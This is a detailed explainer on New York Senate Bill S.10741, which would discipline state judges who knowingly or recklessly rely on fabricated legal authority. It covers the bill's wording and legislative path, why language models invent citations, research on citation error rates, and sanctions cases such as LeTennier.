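# New York Senate Bill S.10741: Discipline for Judges Who Rely on Fabricated Legal Authority

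## What is S.10741, and where does it stand?

S.10741 is a New York State Senate bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to rely, knowingly or recklessly, on invented law in a ruling. State Senator Michelle Hinchey, a Democrat from Kingston, introduced it on November 16, 2026, after several judges elsewhere in the United States admitted that their orders contained errors made by artificial intelligence (AI) tools. The bill is not law. It was before the Senate's Rules Committee shortly after Hinchey introduced it, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026), a report on an AI news site.

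The bill would add a section to the Judiciary Law, the state statute on New York's courts and the people who work in them. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct (the Commission), which investigates complaints against state judges and can discipline them, would decide whether a judge had broken the new rule. The Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that using AI would not by itself be misconduct, though its headline could suggest that Hinchey wants AI out of the courts altogether. The offense concerns "fabricated legal authority", the bill's term for law that does not exist and for real law described in a materially false way. Bot Mutiny reads this as a wider matter than whether the judge used a particular piece of software.

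### Why rulings cite law, and who writes them

Judges normally explain their decisions and base those explanations on legal authority, such as a statute, a regulation, or an earlier court decision. Earlier decisions carry special weight in American courts because judges must follow the rulings of higher courts. For example, if there is any doubt, a trial judge in Queens who finds that a landlord gave a tenant proper notice will cite the appeals court decision that settled what proper notice is.

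The citation lets other people check the judge's work. Suppose the tenant loses. Her lawyer looks up the decision and may find that it concerned a different kind of lease, which gives her a ground for appeal. If the decision does not exist, the lawyer may spend hours confirming that, and the tenant has lost under a rule that perhaps no court ever laid down. S.10741 would not reverse the ruling. Bot Mutiny points out that disciplining a judge is separate from correcting a ruling, so she would still have to appeal.

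Law clerks, interns and assistants (the chambers staff) have long done much of the research for judges' rulings and often write the first draft, which the judge then revises and signs. Someone other than the judge may therefore have put a false citation into a ruling. In one federal case in New Jersey, the judge attributed the invented material to a law school intern who had used the chatbot ChatGPT without permission, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Hinchey's bill would still hold the judge who issues the ruling responsible.

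What ChatGPT did there is usually called hallucination, which means that an AI system produces false content as if it were true. A made-up case can have a believable title, court and date, so it looks like any other case. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* also lists false reasoning, false quotations and false holdings (a holding is the point of law that a court decided). These are harder to spot in a real case, because someone who looks it up will find that it exists and may not check further.

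The best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, involved lawyers. As Alexander Paykin recounts in *Is This AI Rule Necessary* (2026), a New York personal injury attorney described a client's case to ChatGPT, asked for supporting authority and received six fabricated cases. The attorney cited them in a court filing. When neither the court nor the other side could find the decisions, the attorney filed copies, which were also fabricated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 sanction and ordered letters sent to the real judges whose names appeared on the fabricated opinions.

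New York's own courts have since faced the same problem. Paykin also reports that in January 2026 the Appellate Division, Third Department, one of the state's mid-level appeals courts, imposed monetary sanctions on a lawyer and a litigant whose filings contained 23 fabricated cases. The opponent and the judge both have reason to look up a lawyer's citations, but a judge's false citation may face no comparable check before the order takes effect. If the parties catch it afterwards, they have the awkward job of telling the judge.

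S.10741 would apply only to judges of New York's state courts, because a state legislature cannot set disciplinary rules for federal judges, even those who sit in New York. The bill would therefore not cover Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan. Nor would it cover at least two of the judges whose errors Hinchey's supporters are likely to cite, who sit on federal courts in New Jersey and Mississippi.

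### Hinchey's reasons

The New York State Senate's *Rules of the Senate of the State of New York* (2025) require a senator who introduces a bill to explain its purposes and intent in a memorandum, and allow the sponsor to add a statement on its likely effect on the judicial system. In the written justification that the Post-Journal quotes, Hinchey argued that New York "should not wait for comparable judicial failures to cause harm" before adopting a "clear rule of judicial accountability" that would leave room for "lawful and responsible uses of AI".

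"Comparable" refers to failures outside New York. Bot Mutiny summarizes a November 17 Reuters report that identified at least three cases across the United States in which judges acknowledged AI fabrications in their rulings. Hinchey's wording implies that the harm in New York is still to come. So far, the evidence for the bill comes from courts it would not govern, though a legislature does not have to wait for a local scandal to act.

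Hinchey told the Queens Daily Eagle that judges make decisions that affect people's freedom and rights, "so we need to ensure their work is based on real case law". She also described the bill as the first in the country to hold judges accountable "when their reliance on AI ...".

That last phrase describes the bill loosely and could mislead. As reported, the rule concerns invented law rather than the use of AI, and it does not seem to require that anyone was harmed. Bot Mutiny reports that the fabricated authority must be material, meaning it could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. The Post-Journal reports that the Commission would also have to consider whether the authority actually changed the outcome. On that reading, a judge could commit misconduct in a ruling that reached the right result.

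The Commission has taken no position on the bill. A week after the bill appeared, a spokesperson told the Queens Daily Eagle that the Commission was reviewing it and had no immediate comment. The Commission's opinion will matter more than most because its members would have to decide what counts as reckless.

Hinchey has worked on AI legislation before. A New York State Senate (2025) press release says that in May 2025, Hinchey and other bill sponsors joined Senator Kristen Gonzalez to present a package of seven AI bills, on subjects including chatbot accountability and the protection of workers from their employers' use of AI.

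### The Rules Committee and the end of the term

S.10741 is in the Rules Committee, though at first sight it seems to belong in the Senate's standing Judiciary Committee. The New York State Senate rules require the majority leader to refer bills by subject, following published guidelines on which statutes belong to which committee, and this bill would amend the Judiciary Law.

The most likely reason the bill went to the Rules Committee is that it arrived in mid-November. Legislative sessions usually end in June, according to the New York State Assembly's *Legislative Process and You* (2022), so the ordinary committees have largely finished for the year by November. The Rules Committee, which the majority leader chairs, is a convenient place to keep a late bill. If that is why the bill went there, the referral doesn't show whether the leadership supports it.

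Hinchey introduced S.10741 in the last weeks of the 2025–2026 term, and the bill will lapse if it does not become law before the term ends. New York's legislature works in two-year terms that begin in January of each odd-numbered year. A bill from the first year carries over into the second under the same number, but no bill carries over into the next term. According to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*, sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not become law, and it then receives a new number. The next session opens on January 6, 2027, the first Wednesday after the first Monday of the year.

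S.10741 was therefore active under that number for about seven weeks. Legislative leaders can call members back to Albany at any time of year, so in principle both houses could pass the bill in December, but Hinchey is not planning on it. She told the Queens Daily Eagle that she would push for passage in the 2027 session. To do that, she will have to reintroduce the bill, which the New York City Bar Association says sponsors routinely do.

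Anyone who follows the bill into 2027 should therefore search by sponsor and subject, and should reread the text. When legislators amend a bill within a term, its number gains a letter to show that the wording has changed (the first amended version would be S.10741-A). A bill reintroduced in January has no such letter, even though Hinchey is free to change any part of it first. The November version may be only a draft that gave the Commission and the courts a couple of months to raise objections.

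### From committee to governor

The new bill will start in a Senate committee, and most bills that fail do so at about this point, without a recorded defeat. The committee can send the bill to the full Senate, amend it, reject it or take no action. If the committee reports it favorably, the bill goes on the Senate's calendar. It normally spends one legislative day on first report and one on second report, then moves to third reading, where senators can first debate it. Senators must have the final text on their desks for three days before they vote, unless the governor sends a "message of necessity" and the Senate accepts it. To pass, the bill needs 32 votes, a majority of the 63 senators.

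The Assembly then repeats the process with its own committees and 150 members. According to the New York State Assembly, Assembly bills that impose criminal or civil sanctions must also go through its Codes Committee, though it is not obvious whether discipline for judges counts as such a sanction. Both houses must pass identical text, so if the Assembly makes any change, the bill goes back to the Senate for agreement.

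After that, the bill goes to the governor. While the legislature is in session, the New York City Bar Association explains, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if the governor does neither. After the legislature has formally adjourned for the year, the governor has 30 days, and a bill left unsigned does not become law. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 42 senators and 100 members of the Assembly.

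Many New York bills never have a chance of getting that far, because nobody introduces them in the other house. Usually, a member of each house sponsors the same text, and legislators call the two bills companions or "same-as" bills. Paykin lists Senate companions for Assembly Bill A.8546, an earlier proposal by Assemblymember Lavine prompted by invented cases in lawyers' filings. For S.10741, Bot Mutiny's account of the Senate page mentions Hinchey but no co-sponsor or Assembly version. Either may have appeared since, or may come with the new bill in January.

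Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* shows how much a companion bill in the other house matters. The group, which monitors state government, counted 13,375 bills in the 2023–2024 term, treating the same bill in both houses as one. The governor signed 1,453 of them into law, just under 11 percent. But 6,769 of the bills, slightly more than half, existed in only one house and so could not pass. Of the 6,606 that had sponsors in both houses, about 22 percent became law. Most of the bills that failed never passed both houses. Of the 1,701 that did pass both, the governor vetoed only 243.

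Those totals cover every kind of bill, so they are at best a rough guide to the chances of a bill about judges. A bill in only one house has no chance of becoming law, but Hinchey can fix that by finding one Assembly member willing to introduce the same text.

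## What would the bill forbid, and what would it still allow?

According to the Post-Journal, S.10741 would find misconduct where a judge "knowingly or recklessly includes, relies on or adopts fabricated legal authority" in an adjudicative writing and that authority is material. A complaint would have to meet every part of this rule, so a judge who made an embarrassing mistake could still avoid discipline if any part were not met.

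News reports omit the number of the new Judiciary Law section and several of its definitions. The details of the materiality test come only from Bot Mutiny, an unsigned site that lists the official text among its sources. The bill's exact wording is on the Senate's website.

### Which judges, and which writings

The Commission can already discipline judges throughout New York's Unified Court System, from the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, to the part-time justices of towns and villages. It has no power over administrative law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies, or over the housing judges of New York City's Civil Court. If "judge" in the bill means only those the Commission can already discipline, the bill excludes both groups. Housing judges hear most of the city's eviction cases, so a tenant who lost her home under an invented precedent might have no grounds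 for a complaint under S.10741 against the judge who cited it.

Town and village justices are probably covered, although many of them are not lawyers. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking entry *S 9795* (2026) describes a separate Senate proposal on the right of people charged with a misdemeanor or felony to appear before a judge or justice with a New York law license, which suggests that some justices don't have one. Justices without legal training are still subject to the active disciplinary system for town courts. The Daily Record's *Court of Appeals — Judicial Misconduct* lists a case against a justice of the Macomb Town Court that reached the state's highest court. Unless the bill contains an unreported exemption, a part-time justice without legal training would be under the same rule as a full-time judge.

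Such a justice usually has no law clerk and may have little practice in looking up cases, so a chatbot that supplies citations is tempting. But town and village courts mostly handle traffic tickets, small claims and minor crimes, and their justices often rule aloud and write nothing that cites a case.

Whether the bill covers a spoken ruling depends on the definition of "adjudicative writing", which Bot Mutiny shortens to "an official writing". A signed decision, order or judgment must qualify. A judge's lecture or law review article presumably does not, because it decides nothing between two parties. Rulings from the bench are less clear. The court reporter's transcript may be the only record of the judge's reasons, and it is official and in writing, but the judge didn't write it. Dissents are also unclear, because a dissenting judge writes in an official role but decides nothing. A sensible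 definition would include them, since lawyers and later courts read and sometimes cite them.

### What makes legal authority fabricated

News reports differ on what counts as fabricated legal authority. The Queens Daily Eagle mentions only statutes and case law that do not exist. Bot Mutiny reports that false quotations and descriptions count too. If so, a judge could break the rule while citing only real cases.

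A recent dispute over a lawyer's brief in Delaware shows why the wider wording matters. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer removed the quotation marks from some fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in place. Those passages were no longer false quotations, but a court that believed them would still have got the law wrong. A rule that covered only law that does not exist might not apply to a judge who did the same thing in an order.

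The wider wording comes close to covering ordinary legal disagreement. Judges often differ about what an earlier decision stands for, and appeals courts regularly tell trial judges that they have misread one, without anyone calling it fabrication. The word "materially" excludes trivial inaccuracies, but it does little to settle whether the wording covers a judge who writes that a court "held" something it only mentioned in passing. An order that presents a repealed statute or an overruled decision as current law raises a similar problem, because the authority exists but the order describes it falsely. News reports on the bill don't make clear whether it would forbid this.

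Invented facts seem to fall outside the rule. The Queens Daily Eagle reports that an order by Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, misnamed the parties and included allegations that were not in the original complaint. Those are serious errors, but party names and allegations are not legal authority. The newspaper writes that New York judges in similar situations could face discipline under Hinchey's bill, but that would be true only if their orders also misstated or invented law.

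### Including, relying on and adopting

A judge would violate the bill by doing any one of the three things it forbids. One is including a fake case, which means letting it appear in the ruling even if it doesn't support the reasoning. Another is relying on the case, which means basing a conclusion on it.

"Adopts" probably refers to text that someone else wrote. New York judges often direct the winning side to draft an order and then sign the draft, with or without changes. Signing makes the draft's citations part of a court order, even though the judge chose none of them. Because the bill uses the word "adopts," the judge could not argue in defense that the lawyer wrote them.

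It could also matter in the appeals courts, where several judges decide a case together and one usually writes the opinion for the others to join. The judges who join have arguably adopted every citation in it. The Commission seems very unlikely to discipline a whole panel over a quotation that one member failed to check, but the verb is broad enough to allow it if the other judges were also reckless.

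### Knowledge and recklessness

A judge acts knowingly if she is aware that the authority is fabricated. Such cases should be rare, because a judge determined to reach a particular result can usually find a real decision to cite and has little reason to use a fake one that the losing lawyer can expose in a few minutes. Most complaints would therefore depend on whether the judge was reckless.

News reports do not give the bill's definition of recklessness, if it has one. The closest definition in New York law is in the Penal Law, the state's criminal code. Under that definition, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave. The definition doesn't govern judicial discipline, but the Commission or a court might borrow it. Civil courts sometimes use a looser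 test that also covers a person who never noticed an obvious risk.

The choice between these tests could decide a case. A judge who has never heard that chatbots invent cases, and who pastes an invented case into an order, is not reckless under the Penal Law's definition because she is unaware of any risk, but she probably is under the looser test. By late 2026 courts had been sanctioning lawyers over invented cases for more than three years, and it is hard to see how a judge could have missed that.

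The Queens Daily Eagle reports that UCS employees may use AI tools on court devices only after an initial training course, so a judge who uses them without it breaks the court system's policy. If the course covers hallucination, a judge who has taken it will struggle to claim ignorance of the risk. Under the stricter test, training would then have the odd effect of making a judge easier to discipline. The Post-Journal reports that the Commission would have to consider a judge's training, but not whether it would count for or against the judge.

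A judge who is careless but not reckless would not break the new rule, but might still be disciplined. Bruce Green, a professor of legal ethics, noted in an article on Fordham Law School's website (2025) that judges can already face sanctions for the kind of errors they find in lawyers' work, since existing rules require them to perform their duties competently. The bill would add a specific offense for the worse cases and seems not to change how careless judges are treated.

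### Materiality and the exclusions

The materiality test that Bot Mutiny reports is easy to meet, because the fabricated authority need only be capable of affecting the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. "Legal analysis" is the broadest of these. Nearly every citation in a well-written ruling supports some step in the judge's reasoning, so hardly any would be immaterial on a literal reading. Hinchey presumably means something narrower, because the bill also excludes immaterial errors, and that exclusion would have little point if such errors almost never happened. It is also unclear whether the judge must have known that the authority mattered. A judge might admit to knowing that a quotation was unreliable but say that she thought nothing depended on it.

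According to the Post-Journal, a judge would not be guilty of misconduct if the errors came solely from good-faith interpretation, were immaterial typographic or clerical errors, or were other immaterial errors that the judge could correct quickly without adverse consequences.

The exclusion for good-faith interpretation is the most important of these. It protects a judge who honestly misreads a precedent. Without it, a losing party could turn any argument about the meaning of a case into a complaint about a "materially false" description. Bot Mutiny describes the exclusion more narrowly, mentioning only good-faith interpretations of unsettled law. If that is the actual wording, a judge who honestly misread a well-settled rule could not use the exclusion. The Commission would still have to find that the judge was reckless, so she might avoid discipline anyway, but she would have lost her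 simplest defense.

The other two exclusions do less than they appear to, because fabricated authority must be material to count as misconduct and an immaterial slip would not qualify anyway. The exclusion for clerical errors would not cover a material one, such as a typist dropping the word "not" from a quoted statute and reversing its meaning. The judge would then have to argue that she was merely careless.

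Correcting the ruling quickly is a defense only if the error was immaterial. Suppose a judge learns on Tuesday that the order she signed on Monday rested on a fake case, and withdraws it within the hour. If she was reckless in signing it, she has still committed misconduct. Her speed would count in her favor only when the Commission weighed the circumstances. Some judges may find that harsh, and it could discourage a few from admitting a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

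### Judges could still use AI

The bill would not ban AI, despite the Post-Journal's headline. A photo caption in the same article also wrongly says the bill would stop judges from using AI to draft opinions. The article describes the offense as knowing or reckless use of AI, but a judge can knowingly use AI without citing anything false.

A judge could therefore ask an AI tool to find cases, summarize the parties' arguments or write a first draft. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes similar uses. Judges and litigators can ask generative AI (AI that produces text) legal questions or have it collect cases on an issue from a chosen jurisdiction. The article also cites a December 2025 report in which the UCS's advisory committee on AI concluded that the technology can "improve the administration of justice". S.10741 would not forbid these uses, as long as the authorities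 in the final ruling were real and the judge described them fairly. A judge would still have to follow the court system's policy on which tools to use.

Another Senate bill would regulate the use of AI itself. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09794* (2026) describes a proposal to require certification of court filings produced with generative AI. An appellant's brief would have to disclose the use of AI and certify that a human had reviewed and verified the content. This requirement would apply even if the AI-assisted brief was flawless, but not if a lawyer invented a case without using AI. Under S.10741, by contrast, an invented case in a judge's opinion may be an offense whether or not AI produced it, and using AI is no offense if the opinion is flawless.

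Under the reported wording, a judge could break the rule even if no one used AI. A law clerk might misremember a case, or someone in chambers might copy a false quotation from an old brief. Hinchey talks about the bill almost entirely in terms of AI, so the official definition may have a limit that news reports have missed. Without one, the Commission would not need to establish whether AI produced a fake citation, or which program did. That would make investigations simpler, since a judge may have no record of where a sentence in a draft came from.

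The sentence that protects AI use could cause a problem if a judge lets AI decide a case. Suppose a judge gave a chatbot the papers in a custody dispute and signed whatever decision it produced, and that all its citations were real and accurate. S.10741 would not cover this, because the order contains no fabricated authority, but most people would still think the judge had failed to do the job. The Commission could still act under older rules on judicial conduct if the protective sentence applies only to the new section. But if the sentence is worded more broadly, the judge might try to use it as a defense. Hinchey would do well to rule that out before reintroducing the bill.

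### One order, five errors

In this invented example, a homeowner notices a leak in March, tells the roofer in September, and sues. Judge Ellery, who sits in a New York trial court, issues an order dismissing the suit because the homeowner waited too long to report the leak. She relies mainly on *Keller v. Boyd*, which is a real appeals court decision within the example and requires customers to report defects promptly.

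Suppose Ellery's only mistake is citing page 214 of *Keller* for a passage on page 241. The decision exists and she has described it correctly, so there is no fabricated legal authority and the complaint fails regardless of what she knew. It would also fail under the exclusion for clerical errors. Courts expect such mistakes. *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026), a Suffolk County trial court decision, carries a notice that the opinion is "uncorrected and subject to revision" before it appears in the printed reports. A wrong page number can be a sign that an AI tool produced the citation, so the homeowner's lawyer might have a reason to check the rest of the order, but the error would not be misconduct.

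Now suppose the page number is right, but Ellery adds a footnote saying that Ohio's courts take the same view. The Ohio case she cites came from an AI research tool and does not exist, and she never looked it up. She has included fabricated authority, so the result depends on whether it was material. Ellery can say that an Ohio decision would not bind a New York court and that the order reads the same without the footnote. The homeowner's lawyer can reply that the case made a debatable rule look widely accepted, and so affected the legal analysis. Ellery probably has the better argument, and a corrected order would remove the footnote without harming anyone. But the test, as Bot Mutiny reports it, is loose enough for the Commission to decide either way.

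A false quotation from *Keller* would be much more serious. In this example, an AI summary falsely attributes to *Keller* a sentence stating that any notice after 90 days is too late. Ellery quotes the sentence and bases the dismissal on it without opening the decision. The quotation is fabricated under the definition as Bot Mutiny describes it, although under the Queens Daily Eagle's shorter description, Ellery could point out that the case exists. The quotation is also clearly material, so the result depends on whether she was reckless.

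If Ellery knew that the tool sometimes made up quotations, the Commission would have a strong case even under the Penal Law's definition, because she could have read the one decision her whole order depended on in a few minutes. Her position would be better if the court system had approved the tool and its quotations had always been accurate when she checked them. The reported text does not settle whether failing to check a decisive quotation is reckless in itself. That may be the bill's most important gap, because a judge who checks her sources will rarely cite a fabricated one by accident.

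The question changes if Ellery didn't use the AI tool herself. Her law clerk of eleven years privately uses a chatbot while drafting the order and cites a fake appeals court case as the main support for the dismissal. The draft looks like all his others, and she signs it. The order is hers and relies on the fake case, so her only defense is her state of mind. Nothing in the news reports suggests that the clerk's knowledge would count as hers. If she had no reason to doubt him, she was probably not reckless. Recklessness would be easier to show if she had caught him with a fake citation before, or if she knew that he used chatbots and had never asked how he checked the results.

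It is unclear from the reported wording how far a judge may trust her staff. Judges have always signed work they did not research themselves, and if the Commission called that reckless, it would condemn the normal practice of many chambers. But if trusting a clerk is a complete defense, the bill might not cover a judge like the one in New Jersey who blamed an intern, one of the cases Hinchey's supporters have in mind.

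Finally, suppose the roofer's lawyer wrote the order. Ellery had announced she would dismiss the case and told him to submit a draft. He included a fake decision, and she signed the draft unchanged. Because the bill uses the word "adopts," she could not argue that the citation was never hers. Under the reported wording, it makes no difference whether the lawyer used a chatbot or made up the decision himself.

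The result again depends on whether Ellery was reckless, and that depends largely on what happened before she signed. If the homeowner's lawyer had told the court in writing that nobody could find the decision, Ellery ignored a specific warning and would have very little defense. If the homeowner had no lawyer and did not respond, no one warned Ellery, and she could say she was entitled to assume that the roofer's lawyer had obeyed his duty not to mislead the court. But he was working for one side, and judges know by now that some lawyers cite fake cases. The Commission might reasonably expect her to check his draft more carefully than her own clerk's, though the reported text does not require a judge to look up every citation in an order that a party has drafted.

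## How does law that does not exist get into a ruling?

Fabricated authority can reach a judge like Ellery when someone in chambers copies an AI tool's answer into a draft, or when a party cites it in a filing that the judge believes. The false law usually comes from a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and ends up in the ruling because nobody checks it properly.

### Why language models invent cases

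A language model writes by predicting, one word or piece of a word at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, including many court decisions. But it doesn't store those decisions as documents it can consult, so it can't look up a case unless it has a search tool.

Suppose Ellery's clerk asks a chatbot for a New York decision that bars a late claim against a roofer. The model has learned the format of a citation: two names with a "v" between them, a volume number, an abbreviation such as "AD3d" for the series of printed reports, a page number and a year. If the case is famous, its citation appeared many times in the training text, and the most likely next number is the right one. For an obscure case, or a point that no court has decided, many numbers are about equally likely, but the model may still produce one. *Hierarchical Memorization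 in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of AI-generated citations, attributes the problem to this kind of training, which favors fluent and plausible text over accurate text.

The model could instead reply that it knows of no such case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often guess because their training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. The paper therefore proposes changing how existing tests are scored. If a wrong answer lost a point, for example, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong.

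Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In legal research, this could bias answers toward what the user hopes to prove. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, Fisher (2026) wrote for a New York appeals court that AI often misrepresents real cases in favor of the person asking. A clerk who asks AI for authority to support a result the judge has already chosen therefore takes an extra risk.

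*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. This matters less to courts than it might seem, because the proof allows for very low error rates and anyone can still look up a model's citations before using them.

Language models seem to cite court decisions less accurately than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the legal sources that several models cited in essay answers. About 67 percent of the precedents were false, compared with 15 percent of the statutes. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so the gap between the two error rates is more informative than the rates themselves. Every model made fewer errors when the researchers supplied the text of the law.

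### What a legal database changes

Legal research tools apply the same idea on a larger scale, through a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a database of real decisions, then gives the model the passages it found, with an instruction to answer from them. A model is much less likely to invent a case when it has real names and page numbers to copy. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases, both sell AI research tools.

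An AI tool that searches for legal sources before writing an answer can still get the law wrong. The search may miss the controlling decision or return a decision from another state. The model may also present the losing side's argument as the court's holding, or use its training to fill a gap in the retrieved passages. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) traces such errors to the search, the writing or the interaction between them.

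In the best-known test of these products, Stanford researchers evaluated leading legal research tools in 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the tools' hallucination rates as 17 to 33 percent. Those rates include answers that misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support them, so they don't measure how often the tools invented cases. The results are now mainly of historical interest because both companies have since released newer tools. Independent error rates for the current versions are hard to find, which makes it harder for judges to decide how far to trust them.

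*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more recent figures for chatbots. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models, each of which had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The requests were for documents like those in which courts had found fake citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the citation combined one case's name with another's volume and page numbers.

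Early GPT-3.5 models got around 25 percent of their citations wrong. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, got 1.23 percent wrong, but GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, got 6.57 percent wrong. If errors were independent, a draft with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-5.1's rate, and about a 12 percent chance at GPT-4o's.

GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and later models may do better, but the study shows that a newer model isn't automatically safer. It also found that newer models put more citations into each document, which leaves more to check. The study did not count false quotations or misdescribed holdings, so the true error rates were higher than these figures.

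### Why false descriptions are harder to catch

A quick search will usually expose an invented case, but to catch a false description of a real one, a clerk has to read the decision, sometimes in full, and understand it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that CourtListener's lookup tool shows whether a case exists, but not whether it supports the point it is cited for.

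Software can help with the reading, though not reliably. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed before 2022, which were unlikely to contain AI-written text already. They added 300 AI-written statements of what cases had held, most of them wrong, and asked several AI systems to find the errors. GPT-5, with access to a legal database, caught 84 percent of the errors overall and 83 percent of the misdescribed holdings. But about six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no error, so a clerk using it would waste a lot of time checking them. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

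GPT-5 did worst on wrong page numbers, catching only 53 percent, partly because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed reports. Better access would fix that, but catching misdescribed holdings also requires understanding the decision. The planted errors may differ from those that chatbots make in real filings, so the detection rates are only a rough guide.

Misdescriptions of real cases may be becoming more common than invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February 2026 opinion in which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that fabricated authority now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* describes an example that came to light soon afterwards. A North Carolina plaintiff without a lawyer alleged that a federal prosecutor's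 brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated several cases. The prosecutor blamed the accidental filing of an unfinished draft. Checking only that the cases existed might not have revealed the errors.

### AI use in chambers

The best evidence on judges' own use of AI comes from a survey led by researchers at Northwestern University and reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 federal judges, with four types of judge represented in proportion to their numbers. They sent out the survey in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3 percent) replied.

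About 62 percent of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent. Just two judges used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. But a judge who writes an opinion without AI can still cite a fake case that an AI tool gave her during research.

Chambers staff seem to use AI somewhat more than judges do. About 40 percent of the judges said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, and the true share may be higher because some judges didn't know what their staff did. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases in the AI memo, 10 were fake. The fakes did no harm because the clerk had already done the research, but a clerk who started with the AI memo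 a day before the deadline might have been less careful.

A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. Judges preferred legal research tools to general chatbots, which should reduce the number of invented cases, but 29 percent had used ChatGPT for work at least occasionally.

These figures are weak evidence about New York's state judges, because the survey covered only federal judges, who usually have law clerks and work under different AI policies. The two groups may also have different research tools, since access and funding vary by court.

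Even for federal judges, the survey is a rough guide. Its margin of error is up to nine percentage points, and judges with an interest in AI may have been more likely to reply, or more reluctant to admit using it. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI in their work after saying in an earlier answer that they did. The survey also measured how often judges used AI, but not how often it misled them.

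### False law in the parties' filings

The other route has left a much longer public record. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting cases in April 2025. His total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* had listed 1,352 earlier that year. The cases come from dozens of countries, and coverage of the United States is especially good.

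The database generally counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material hallucinated by AI, usually a fake citation, although Charlotin includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. According to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), people who filed hallucinated material most often used chatbots.

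Charlotin's list mostly records fake citations that somebody caught. It can't include those that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to end up in a ruling.

Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem given how few cases there are overall. In June, Liu and colleagues described a steady rise in filings with fake citations and predicted that the problem would not correct itself. The later figures are evidence against that prediction, but not conclusive, because Charlotin may still find more cases from recent months, and courts will catch fewer errors if they are shifting from invented cases to misdescribed ones.

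### The LeTennier appeal

In January 2026, the Third Department punished the use of 23 fabricated cases in a foreclosure dispute. Jean LeTennier had defaulted on a mortgage in Delaware County, lost the case and kept trying to reopen it. LeTennier's lawyer cited six nonexistent cases in the opening brief on appeal. The bank's lawyers noticed and asked for sanctions. LeTennier's side called the cases citation or formatting errors and promised to correct them, but then cited more fake cases to oppose the sanctions. Two later letters to the court contained still more. The fakes appeared in five filings, and more than half came after the bank had pointed out the problem.

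One of the fake cases, "Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v Regan", supposedly clarified the rule at the center of the appeal. Its citation led to an Illinois case with a different name. The filings also misdescribed real cases. They cited *Wells Fargo Bank v Erobobo* for the rule that a foreclosure is void if a trust was not properly formed, but the court in that case had held the opposite.

When the court went back through LeTennier's earlier papers, it found nonexistent cases in a motion that had won LeTennier some relief. Fisher gives this detail, the most worrying in the opinion, only one sentence and doesn't explain what the relief was or whether the fake cases affected it. Nothing suggests that a judge repeated the cases in a ruling, but the New York court that granted the relief apparently didn't notice they were fabricated.

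The lawyer admitted using AI and estimated that 90 percent of the citations were accurate, which the court called unacceptable. It fined the lawyer $5,000 over the fabricated cases. New York Appellate Digest (2026) reports that the court also fined the lawyer and LeTennier $2,500 each for pursuing a baseless appeal. The opinion doesn't forbid lawyers to use AI, but it requires them to check every document they file, as they would check the work of a paralegal or an intern.

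### Wilner's near miss

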